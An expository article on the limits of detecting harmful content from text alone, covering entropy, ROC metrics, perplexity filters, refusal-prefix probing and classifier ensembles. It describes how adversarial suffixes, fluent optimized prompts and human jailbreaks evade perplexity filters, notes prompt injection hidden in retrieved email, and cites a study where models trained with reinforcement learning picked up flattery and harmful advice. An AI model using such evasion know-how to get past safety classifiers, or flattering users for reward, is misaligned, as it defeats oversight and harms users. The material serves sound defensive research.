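# Information-theoretic limits on detecting harmful content from text alone

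## The detection task and how it is measured

Harmful-content detection is the automatic sorting of text into harmful and harmless under a stated policy. Companies that run AI assistants apply it to users' requests and the assistant's replies, and social networks apply it to posts. Many current detectors are guard models, which are language models that a developer has trained or prompted to judge whether a request or response is harmful. A text-only detector is any rule that decides from the text alone, without information about its author, setting or consequences. The text-only limit is the best performance any such detector can reach on a given population of texts and labels. More training data or computing power cannot raise this limit, because a text-only detector can use only what the text reveals.

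Detection from text alone is limited because a detector must give identical messages the same score, even when their senders' intentions differ. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a programme of freer model access for trusted security workers, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might send this request before patching a product, while a criminal might send it with code taken from the same product to look for a way in. If the two messages match character for character, the score cannot reflect which person wrote a given one. It can reflect only that the message concerns software security and, with representative training examples, how often such messages come from people who mean harm. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) likewise observes that identical query text cannot by itself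 reveal a difference in hidden intent.

Real examples are easy to find. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, collected 150 questions from a public security forum, and three experts sorted them into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. "Ambiguous" covered requests for dual-use capabilities, which serve defence and attack alike, and requests where the sender's authorization was unclear. (The equal thirds come from the design of the benchmark, so they do not estimate how often ambiguity occurs in practice.)

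The detection task has three variables. X is the text under judgment. Y is the harm label a detector tries to predict, either harmful or not harmful under a stated policy. C is the context, meaning information outside X, such as earlier messages, the reply, the author's history or the author's verified role. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) defines context the same way for language in general, as everything other than the current utterance. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) separates intent from context and writes the label as a joint function of the request's text, the intent behind it and the context of use, which includes authorization, role and target. In the notation used here, any information about intent that is missing from the text belongs to C.

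When a sender writes "I have permission to test this server", the statement is part of X, but whether it is true is part of C. Some products also use more than one message as input. Iris Content Guard, a classifier that scores requests and responses in 14 harm categories, uses the earlier turns of a conversation when it scores the latest one (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026, *Iris Content Guard*). It is text-only if X is the whole conversation, but it has some context if X is only the last message. A claim about the limit is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which definition of X it uses.

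### What the label records

Studies of harmful text often use "harmful" for different detection targets. The simplest target is harmful wording, such as slurs, threats, and the vocabulary of weapons or malware. This label depends only on the text, so a text-only detector could in principle be perfect.

Dangerous vocabulary alone does not make a request harmful, because the same words can serve opposite purposes. Schwarz describes a malicious program that one person wants to analyze during an authorized incident response and another wants to adapt for unauthorized deployment. Schwarz therefore labels the expressed request, meaning the action the text asks for, and counts it as harmful if carrying it out would materially enable harm. The text contains most of the information needed for this label, and a careful reader can usually find it.

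Text gives less direct evidence of harmful intent and harmful outcome, though people sometimes state their intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark for how models handle dual-use tasks, contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same underlying task, matched for subject and complexity. A detector can use the differences in wording between these versions to infer intent, but it can't tell a developer from a criminal from the text alone when both type the same words.

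Whether a prompt leads to harm depends on how the model replies. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available language models and compared each prompt's label with the label on each reply. For example, one model might refuse a question about getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, while another lists the steps. Across 41,944 prompt-reply pairs, the two labels agreed 50.46% of the time. About half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies complied with a malicious intent.

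Part of that gap comes from how the prompts were labelled. More than four-fifths of the malicious labels came from datasets where "malicious" meant prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions, which need not involve a dangerous request. But replies to the same prompt also varied between models, and relabelling the prompts would not remove that variation. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. A detector given only the prompt therefore lacks much of the information that determines whether the reply is harmful.

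The text-only limit therefore depends on what the annotators labelled. For the same texts, it can be close to perfect when the labels describe wording and far lower when they describe intent. It also depends on the policy, because the same text can have a different Y under a different policy. When Ovalle and colleagues tested their classifier on public benchmarks, they used two language models to check every existing label against the team's own 14-category policy. For 16.0% of the requests, both models marked the label as conflicting with the policy.

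### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how much one thing reveals about another. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) defines its unit, the bit, as the information in a fact that rules out half of the probability. An outcome with probability p therefore carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer outcomes carry more. In language modeling, this quantity is called surprisal, the negative log of the probability a model gives a token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it.

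Entropy is the average of this quantity over all possible outcomes. For the harm label it measures how uncertain Y is before anyone looks at the text:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses has about 0.011 bits, because guessing tails is almost always right.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the text. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the average number of bits the text supplies about the label:

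I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Pinkard and Waller describe an observer who sees only a black and white photograph of an object drawn from an urn of coloured shapes. Mutual information measures how much the shape reveals about the colour. It is zero when the two are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either one. Unlike correlation, which captures only linear relationships, mutual information captures any form of statistical dependence, so results based on it can cover every possible detector.

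Conditional mutual information is the average further reduction in uncertainty from learning the context when the text is already in hand:

I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)

A hypothetical set of 200 requests illustrates all of these quantities. Half the senders have permission to test the code in question, and half do not.

| Text of the request | Sender has permission | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
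| Find the vulnerabilities in this code | Yes | 0 | 50 |
| Find the vulnerabilities in this code | No | 50 | 0 |
| Write a birthday poem | Yes | 0 | 50 |
| Write a birthday poem | No | 0 | 50 |

A quarter of the requests are harmful, so H(Y) is 0.81 bits. The text fully determines whether a poem request is harmful, but a vulnerability request is equally likely to be harmful or harmless given its text. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.50 bits, and the mutual information is 0.31 bits. Knowing permission as well removes the remaining uncertainty, so the conditional mutual information is 0.50 bits. A text-only detector gets an average of 50 of the 200 requests wrong whether it flags all of the vulnerability requests, none of them, or a random selection. General theorems relate information in bits to error rates in more complicated populations.

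Context cannot add more bits than the text has left open. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) lists this among the basic properties of mutual information: what one learns is at most the uncertainty there was. Rearranging the last formula shows what that leftover uncertainty consists of:

H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,C) + I(Y;C|X)

Cheng and Cotterell use the same identity for a speaker's intended meaning. They assume that the first term on the right, the ambiguity that remains with context, is generally small, since people mostly understand each other. That assumption is less justified for harm labels. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated model replies about mental health agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Some of the uncertainty about harm comes from disagreement between judges, which more information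 about the sender would not remove.

Researchers applied these tools to text classifiers before the current guard models appeared. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (Wang, Gales and Raina, 2024) separates the influence of a text's meaning from that of its phrasing, and finds that meaning dominates in sentiment classification.

### Scores, thresholds and rare harm

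Researchers seldom report a detector's performance in bits. Most detectors give each text a score, and an operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the text. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold.

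The area under that curve, AUROC, summarises it in a single number. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a clinical prediction study, interprets AUROC as the probability that a randomly selected positive case scores higher than a randomly selected negative one. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless texts score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 whatever the mix of harmful and harmless texts, which *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* considers an advantage of the measure.

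An operator, however, runs a detector at one threshold, its operating point, and faces the errors that threshold produces. Many studies therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts at that rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports one detector with an average AUROC of 0.982 that catches 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. A publicly available safety classifier on the same test had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%. Far more extreme cases are possible. False-positive rates below 1% take up one hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector that catches nothing in that region could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

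F1, a common score that balances the share of harmful texts caught against the share of flags that are correct, can also hide differences between models when each keeps its default threshold. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, Iris Content Guard and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had F1 scores of 88.8% and 88.5% on requests. When each model was limited to flagging 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The gap arises because reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold enough to meet that limit also misses many harmful requests.

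Results at a single operating point are noisy. With 250 harmless prompts in a test set, a 1% false-positive rate amounts to two or three prompts, so the result depends on the few that happen to score highest. As a compromise, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the area under the curve with false-positive rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the low rates more weight without relying on any one of them.

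None of these rates says how often a flag is right. That share, the precision, also depends on the base rate, the proportion of all texts that are harmful. Take 100,000 texts of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector that catches 80% of harmful texts at a 1% false-positive rate, much like Llorente-Saguer's. There are 100 harmful texts, and the detector flags 80 of them. There are 99,900 harmless texts, and it flags 999. Of 1,079 flags, 80 are correct, or about 7%. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula, where π is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates:

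precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

AUROC hides this because it compares one harmful text with one harmless text at a time, so the ratio of harmless to harmful texts doesn't affect it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are, while its AUROC stays the same. At the lower attack rate, cutting wrongful interventions to 0.1% of benign interactions raises precision to 47.4%. When harm is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate, so a detector must avoid flagging the harmless texts that look most harmful.

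Base rates this low are common. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence on Facebook of violent and graphic content was 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of the year, and that of adult nudity and sexual activity was 0.07–0.08%. Meta also reported that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook was correct, though this figure covers the whole platform rather than one detector. To match that 91% at a base rate of 0.2% while catching 80% of harmful items, a detector could flag only about one in 6,300 harmless items.

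Test sets rarely reflect how uncommon harmful content is in practice. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect hijacked or misbehaving AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. With the attack rate held at 2%, changing only the share of difficult harmless cases moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

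## Surprisal as a signal of harm

The simplest text-only detectors score a text by how well a language model predicts it. Some need labelled examples only to choose a threshold, which makes them easy to build.

### Computing the score

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. The language model then reads from left to right and, at each position, gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The detector looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next and takes its negative logarithm. For a text x of n tokens, the average surprisal in bits is:

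s(x) = (1/n) Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power s(x). In this example, the words of the message "Please water my plants" are one token each and have the following invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability after the tokens before it | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Please | 1/64 | 6 |
| water | 1/32 | 5 |
| my | 1/4 | 2 |
| plants | 1/8 | 3 |

The total is 16 bits, so the average is 4 bits and the perplexity is 16. A filter that flags averages above 8 bits lets the message through.

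Suppose someone adds two garbled tokens with surprisals of 14 and 16 bits. The message now totals 46 bits over six tokens, an average of 7.7, and still passes because the ordinary words lower the average. A windowed filter splits the text into short stretches, averages the surprisal within each and keeps the highest result. With windows of two tokens, the averages are 5.5, 2.5 and 15 bits, so the filter flags the message.

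### Flagging high perplexity

Interest in these filters grew in 2023, when researchers published an algorithm that finds gibberish-looking strings of tokens that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 such prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small, openly available language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

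They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some of these had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. The high scores came from single words and short phrases, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The best single threshold, about 1,000, gave an F2 score of 87.2%, where F2 is like F1 but gives more weight to catching attacks. A small classifier that used both perplexity and the number of tokens reached 94.2%. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training), because the perplexity of these jailbreaks was like that of ordinary text.

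Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested an average filter and a windowed filter on the same kind of attack. They set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filters pass all of those requests and flag only less predictable text. At most 1% of the attack prompts got past either filter on the five models tested. But the average filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a system that blocks whatever it flags. They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* narrows the window to a single token and uses next-token probabilities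 to identify individual adversarial tokens.

### Flagging low perplexity

A filter can also flag text for having low perplexity instead of high. *Perplexed by Quality* (Jansen, Tong and colleagues, 2022) describes such a filter, meant to remove adult and harmful pages from web text before developers train language models on it. The filter uses an n-gram model trained only on pages tagged "adult". The model estimates each word's probability from counts of short word sequences. Pages that resemble its training text get a low perplexity, so the filter flags every page below a threshold.

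The best F1 score on the validation set rose from 78.4% with 2,634 training pages to 99.97% with 23,702. The higher score used a perplexity threshold of 13.51, which also gave a score of 99% on separate test data. But the harmful texts in these tests came from a web crawl, while the harmless ones came from collections such as Wikipedia and company emails, so a model could score well by recognising crawled web pages, whatever their content.

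The results on the crawl itself were much weaker. In a file that had supplied some of the training pages, the filter flagged all 28 pages tagged as adult. In a file not used for training, it flagged 4 of 31. Jansen and colleagues suggest that adult pages differ so much that a model trained on some of them does not recognise the rest.

### Why the two filters point in opposite directions

Both filters approximate part of the same ideal score. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no detector with a given false-positive rate catches more harmful texts than one that sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

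LR(x) = p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)

The numerator is the probability of the text among harmful texts, and the denominator is its probability among harmless ones. Let S_H(x) be the total surprisal of the text under a perfect model of harmful text, and S_B(x) its total surprisal under a perfect model of harmless, or benign, text. Taking logarithms gives:

log₂ LR(x) = S_B(x) − S_H(x)

The best possible score is therefore the surprisal under the model of harmless text (S_B) minus the surprisal under the model of harmful text (S_H), with higher scores giving more evidence of harm. Alon and Kamfonas flag high values of something close to S_B, while Jansen and colleagues flag low values of an approximation of S_H. Using one term alone works nearly as well as using both only when the other term is nearly the same for all the texts being compared.

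Garbled strings come close to meeting that condition. If an attacker drew tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, every string of n tokens would have the same S_H, n log₂ V. The ratio would then depend only on the ordinary surprisal and the length. Length matters because evidence adds up over tokens. If S_B exceeds S_H by 3 bits per token, two tokens supply 6 bits of evidence and thirty tokens supply 90. This helps explain why Alon and Kamfonas got better results by using length as well as perplexity, since many of their false alarms were very short prompts.

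Most filters use a general language model, whose training text mixes harmless and harmful material. Suppose that such a model matched the whole population of texts perfectly, with surprisal S_G(x), and that a share π of the texts were harmful. Bayes' rule then gives:

log₂ P(harmful | x) = S_G(x) − S_H(x) − log₂(1/π)

Even a perfect general model supplies only S_G. The detector also needs S_H, which must come from a second model or another source of information about harmful text.

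| Text | General surprisal, S_G | Surprisal under the model of harmful text, S_H | S_G − S_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know where you sleep | 20 bits | 14 bits | +6 bits |
| I know where you parked | 20 bits | 26 bits | −6 bits |

The two messages have the same length and general surprisal, so a perplexity filter must treat them alike. But if 1 in 1,000 texts is harmful, the probability of harm is 6.4% for the first message and about 0.0016% for the second, a ratio of 4,096.

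### Why fluent harmful text passes

The same formula limits how surprising harmful text can be. A probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0, and therefore:

S_G(x) ≤ S_H(x) + log₂(1/π)

If the fraction of texts that are harmful, π, is 1 in 1,000, then log₂(1/π) is about 10 bits. A harmful text can then be at most about 10 bits more surprising under a perfect general model than under a model built specifically for harmful text. This limit applies to the whole text, so for a 100-token message it averages about 0.1 bits per token.

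Ordinary differences in wording change surprisal by far more than that. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexities of three harmless sentences. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd", with a typo, scores 1,045. Compared with the first sentence, reversing the meaning adds 0.8 bits per token and the typo adds 2.9. A filter at Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000 would flag only the misspelled review.

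Real models are imperfect, and the limit can fail for text unlike anything in their training data. This is why filters that flag high perplexity catch garbled strings. A harmful request in clear English uses common words in a common order, like many sentences in the training data. The request's surprisal depends mostly on its topic, style and length.

Tests on attacks support this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested perplexity thresholds against instructions that an attacker hides in material a model retrieves, such as an email. The thresholds worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produces readable text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 examples, and the maximum perplexity of only 2. Perplexity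 also varied so much between examples that any threshold would have caused many errors.

Attackers can also aim for fluency. When Jain and colleagues made the attack algorithm favour low perplexity as well as compliance, almost all its prompts could pass the average-perplexity filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The added constraint also made the attack about as ineffective as a plain request. Those were 2023 algorithms, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that newer attacks of this type can match the perplexity of normal prompts. Its method tracks the entropy of the model's next-token predictions and detects sustained rises, using a running total that falls back after an isolated spike. The method still relies on traces of an automated attack, which a person who simply asks for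 something harmful does not leave.

### Entropy and the responding model

Several newer methods measure the surprisal or entropy of something other than the text's wording. Many of them use the model that will answer the prompt, so they cannot run on a text alone.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Surprisal of the text | The text and any language model |
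| Entropy across layers | How uncertainty about the next token changes along a prompt | The text and a model whose internal layers are accessible |
| Response entropy | Average uncertainty at each token of a reply | The responding model's full next-token probabilities |
| TokenSAR | Weighted surprisal of the first ten tokens of a reply | The responding model's token probabilities |
| Prefix Probing | Probabilities of fixed openings to a reply | The responding model's token probabilities |
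| Relative harmful surprisal | Perplexity of harmful replies relative to safe ones | The model under study and two sets of labelled replies |

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) defines relative harmful surprisal as the logarithm of the ratio of a model's mean perplexity on harmful replies to its mean perplexity on safe ones. It is zero when the two means are equal and positive when harmful replies are more surprising. Unlike the likelihood ratio, which compares two models on one text, this measure describes a single model across two sets of texts, so it cannot classify an individual text.

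Relative harmful surprisal was meant to predict which models would pick up harmful behaviour during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some replies over others. Eleven models were trained in three simulated settings where bad advice or flattery could please some users. Before training, the measure had almost no correlation with model size (0.00 to 0.13 across the settings), although more capable models within a family tended to assign higher surprisal to harmful replies. After training, larger models behaved less harmfully in one setting and more harmfully in the other two. The surprisal scores did not predict this difference between settings.

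Entropy at a model's intermediate layers can be computed from the prompt alone, but this requires access to the model's internals. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) converts the internal state at a middle layer into next-token probabilities and computes their entropy at each position in the prompt. Unlike an activation probe, the method trains no classifier on those states. It scores a prompt by the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Entropy tends to fall along harmful prompts in the Llama and Qwen models tested and to rise in Gemma, so the user must first determine the direction for each model from labelled examples.

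The average AUROC over six pairings of harmful and harmless prompt sets was 0.94 for Llama, 0.94 for Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma. It fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44 when the harmless prompts closely resembled harmful requests, which means the harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together more than whether it is harmful.

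Other researchers look for the signal in the reply. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) averaged the entropy of the next-token probabilities over each reply to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Unlike surprisal, entropy does not depend on which token the model produced. Harmful replies had higher average entropy than safe refusals in all four models. The gap was largest in Llama-3.1-8B (1.161 for harmful replies and 0.477 for refusals) and smallest in Qwen2.5-7B (1.016 and 0.651).

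Despite their different averages, harmful replies and refusals overlap considerably in entropy. In the study, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which equals the largest difference between the true- and false-positive rates at any threshold, ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. Even at 0.57, a threshold that caught 80% of the harmful replies would flag at least 23% of the refusals. The comparison also leaves out ordinary helpful answers. Refusals tend to repeat a few stock phrases, so high entropy may simply mean that the model is answering rather than refusing. Shen and colleagues use entropy mainly as a training signal, rewarding a model for its low-entropy replies, which does not require entropy to classify individual texts accurately.

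TokenSAR, which includes ordinary answers, started as a way to detect false statements by language models. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to jailbreaks. The responding model generates ten tokens, and the score is the average of their surprisals, weighted by how much removing each token changes the meaning of the sentence.

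For Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for harmless prompts, 0.12 for plainly worded malicious prompts and 0.44 for jailbreaks. The malicious prompts scored low because the model refused them in a standard phrase that it produced with high confidence. A high score therefore points to a jailbreak that may have worked, and a low score can come from a harmless request or a refused one. This pattern did not hold for Vicuna 13B, where jailbreaks succeeded 96% of the time by the study's keyword count but scored slightly lower than harmless prompts (0.16 against 0.19).

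Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at the 75th percentile of harmless prompts so that calibrating it doesn't require running attacks. About a quarter of harmless prompts therefore exceed it. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were a jailbreak, a system that caught every jailbreak would still raise about 250 false alarms for each one.

### Comparing compliant and refusing openings

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, use the responding model's tendency to refuse as the signal, without waiting for it to write a reply. The method places a few fixed openings after the prompt, some compliant ("Of course") and some refusing ("I'm sorry"), and reads off the probability of each. With ℓ as the average log-probability per token over a set of openings, the score is:

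score(x) = ℓ_refuse(x) − ℓ_comply(x)

If the refusing openings have an average log-probability of −0.5 and the compliant ones −3.0, the score is 2.5, which suggests a harmful prompt. The score is again a difference of two surprisals, here the surprisal of compliance minus that of refusal, but both come from one model and concern the reply.

A safety-trained model's odds of refusing a prompt give a rough estimate of the odds that the prompt is harmful, because developers train models to refuse prompts that violate their policies. A perplexity filter has no such information about harm, so it can estimate only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

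Prefix Probing's average F1 score on five public datasets of harmful and harmless prompts ranged from 78.6% to 86.1% across eight models. A perplexity filter with its threshold fixed at 50 scored between 23.4% and 36.9%. Another threshold might have helped the filter, since flagging every prompt in a test set that is half harmful gives an F1 of 67%. Prefix Probing added only 3 to 15 milliseconds of delay because it reuses the processing the model already does on the prompt.

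The choice of openings matters a lot for some models. Yang and colleagues compared handwritten openings with openings from an automatic search, which used a few dozen labelled prompts to find the word sequences whose probability differed most between harmful and harmless requests. For Qwen2.5-72B, the two kinds did almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.912 and 0.915. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, the handwritten openings scored 0.299 and the searched ones 0.840. Openings found for reasoning models transferred poorly to conversational models, and vice versa, so each type of model needs its own search.

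The score depends on the refusal policy that a developer trained into the responding model. If that model readily answers a kind of request that another operator considers harmful, the score will be low and the request will pass.

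## Supervised classifiers and what combining them gains

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless text, so unlike a perplexity filter, it can estimate both probabilities in the likelihood ratio. These classifiers range from small models that run in milliseconds to guard models with billions of parameters, and operators often combine several.

### From a policy to a decision

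Development starts with a written policy that tells annotators what to count as harmful. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a competition on German tweets whose labels partly follow criminal law. A rude tweet counts as defamation only if it meets the legal standard. Examples of some harms are scarce. Only 27 of about 16,400 tweets labelled for violence glorified it, so Steigerwald and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write extra training examples for the rare categories.

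Next, an encoder turns each text into a fixed-length list of numbers. The encoder that Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, use represents a prompt as 384 numbers and gives prompts with similar meanings similar lists. One of their classifiers, a logistic regression, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

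score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A prompt with a z of 2 scores 0.88, and one with a z of −2 scores 0.12. At the default threshold of 0.25, the system blocks the first and allows the second. Guard models do the same job with a larger language model. Developers train it further on labelled examples, either to write the label as text or to feed a small classification layer that produces the score.

A classifier's score overstates the chance of harm if harmful prompts are rarer in everyday use than in its training data. Ahmed and colleagues trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and on such data a well-calibrated score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 real prompts is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 999, or a 9% chance of harm.

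The right threshold also depends on the kind of text. With a threshold of 0.25, the best Reflex-Guard classifier caught none of 60 harmful requests placed inside harmless-looking templates, and with 0.03 it caught all 60. Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower threshold caused no false alarms, because no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027. This claim is hard to reconcile with the same classifier's reported precision of 95.2% at 0.25, which requires some harmless prompts to score above 0.25. All the harmless prompts came from one collection and the harmful ones from others, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

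### Ways to combine classifiers

Suppose three classifiers score a text 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the threshold for flagging is 0.5. Under majority voting, the text passes by two votes to one. Averaging the scores gives 0.57, so the text is flagged. Averaging takes account of how confident each classifier is, which helps only if their scores are on comparable scales.

Stacking trains a further model on the members' scores, using separate labelled examples. That model can learn that one member is reliable on threats and another on fraud. Routing sends each text to the member best suited to it, or only the uncertain cases to a slower model. This saves computation, but a routing mistake can prevent a harmful text from reaching the one member that would have detected it.

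*MoJE* (Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024), an early system for detecting jailbreaks, runs every prompt through four simple classifiers based on word counts, each trained on a different jailbreak collection. If any classifier's score reaches 0.5, the system returns the highest score, and otherwise it returns the average. An average of scores below 0.5 is also below 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.5 the system flags a prompt exactly when at least one classifier does. This rule catches more attacks than any one classifier but also accumulates their false alarms. If each of the four flagged a different 1% of harmless prompts, the system would flag 4%.

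Cornacchia and colleagues report that MoJE detected 90% of attacks and outperformed four existing products, including Llama Guard, an early guard model from Meta. But they trained MoJE on data from the same collections as the test prompts, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from combining classifiers.

### Why the gain runs out

Combining helps when members make different mistakes, because an error by one can cancel an error by another. Suppose k classifiers score a text, the error in each score has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

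Var(average) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives the same sum for votes that are either right or wrong. The second term shrinks as members are added, but the first does not depend on k. With σ² = 1, the formula gives:

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.733 | 0.933 |
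| 7 | 0.143 | 0.657 | 0.914 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.620 | 0.905 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.600 | 0.900 |

At a correlation of 0.6, seven members reduce the variance to 0.657, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.6. Two members with independent errors would reduce it to 0.5. Three members achieve two-thirds of the possible reduction and seven achieve six-sevenths, whatever the correlation.

Averaging classifiers' scores does not remove a bias they share. If seven classifiers all score harmless slang 0.3 too high on average, their combined score is also 0.3 too high on average. The formula describes only the scatter around that average.

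Correlation matters just as much when a text must get past two detectors. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both miss it, where p₁ and p₂ are their separate miss rates:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each detector misses 10% of harmful texts and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.6, both miss 6.4%.

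### Where correlated errors come from

Classifiers from different companies may have learned from much the same material. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and check software, lists overlapping public training data, common base models and common test suites as reasons models from different vendors share errors. It cites an experiment in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent. Classifiers trained on the same mislabelled examples also tend to learn the same mistake. Annotators disagree about what is harmful, so some apparent shared errors reflect uncertainty in the labels.

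Missing context can make classifiers' errors correlated even when the classifiers are built differently. In the earlier example of 200 requests, half of the identical vulnerability requests were harmful. An ideal text-only classifier would score every vulnerability request 0.5 and every poem request 0. Seven such classifiers would all score the harmful vulnerability requests 0.5 too low and the harmless ones 0.5 too high, so their errors would have a correlation of 1. Combining them could not help, because the combined score would still depend only on the text.

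Few studies measure the correlation directly. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, earlier work recommended layering safeguards without measuring the correlation for any pair. They tested seven safeguards around a language model. Failures in two runs of the same test with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, largely because some harmful requests were easier to get through than others. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Only one of the seven was a guard model, so the result does not give ρ for two guard models reading ordinary text.

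### Measured gains

Steigerwald and colleagues give one of the more detailed accounts of an ensemble for harmful text. They entered four tasks on tweets from a right-wing extremist network: detecting calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence and defamation. For each task, nine fine-tuned models voted. They formed three groups that differed in language model, training method or the categories they learned. The system came first in all four tasks.

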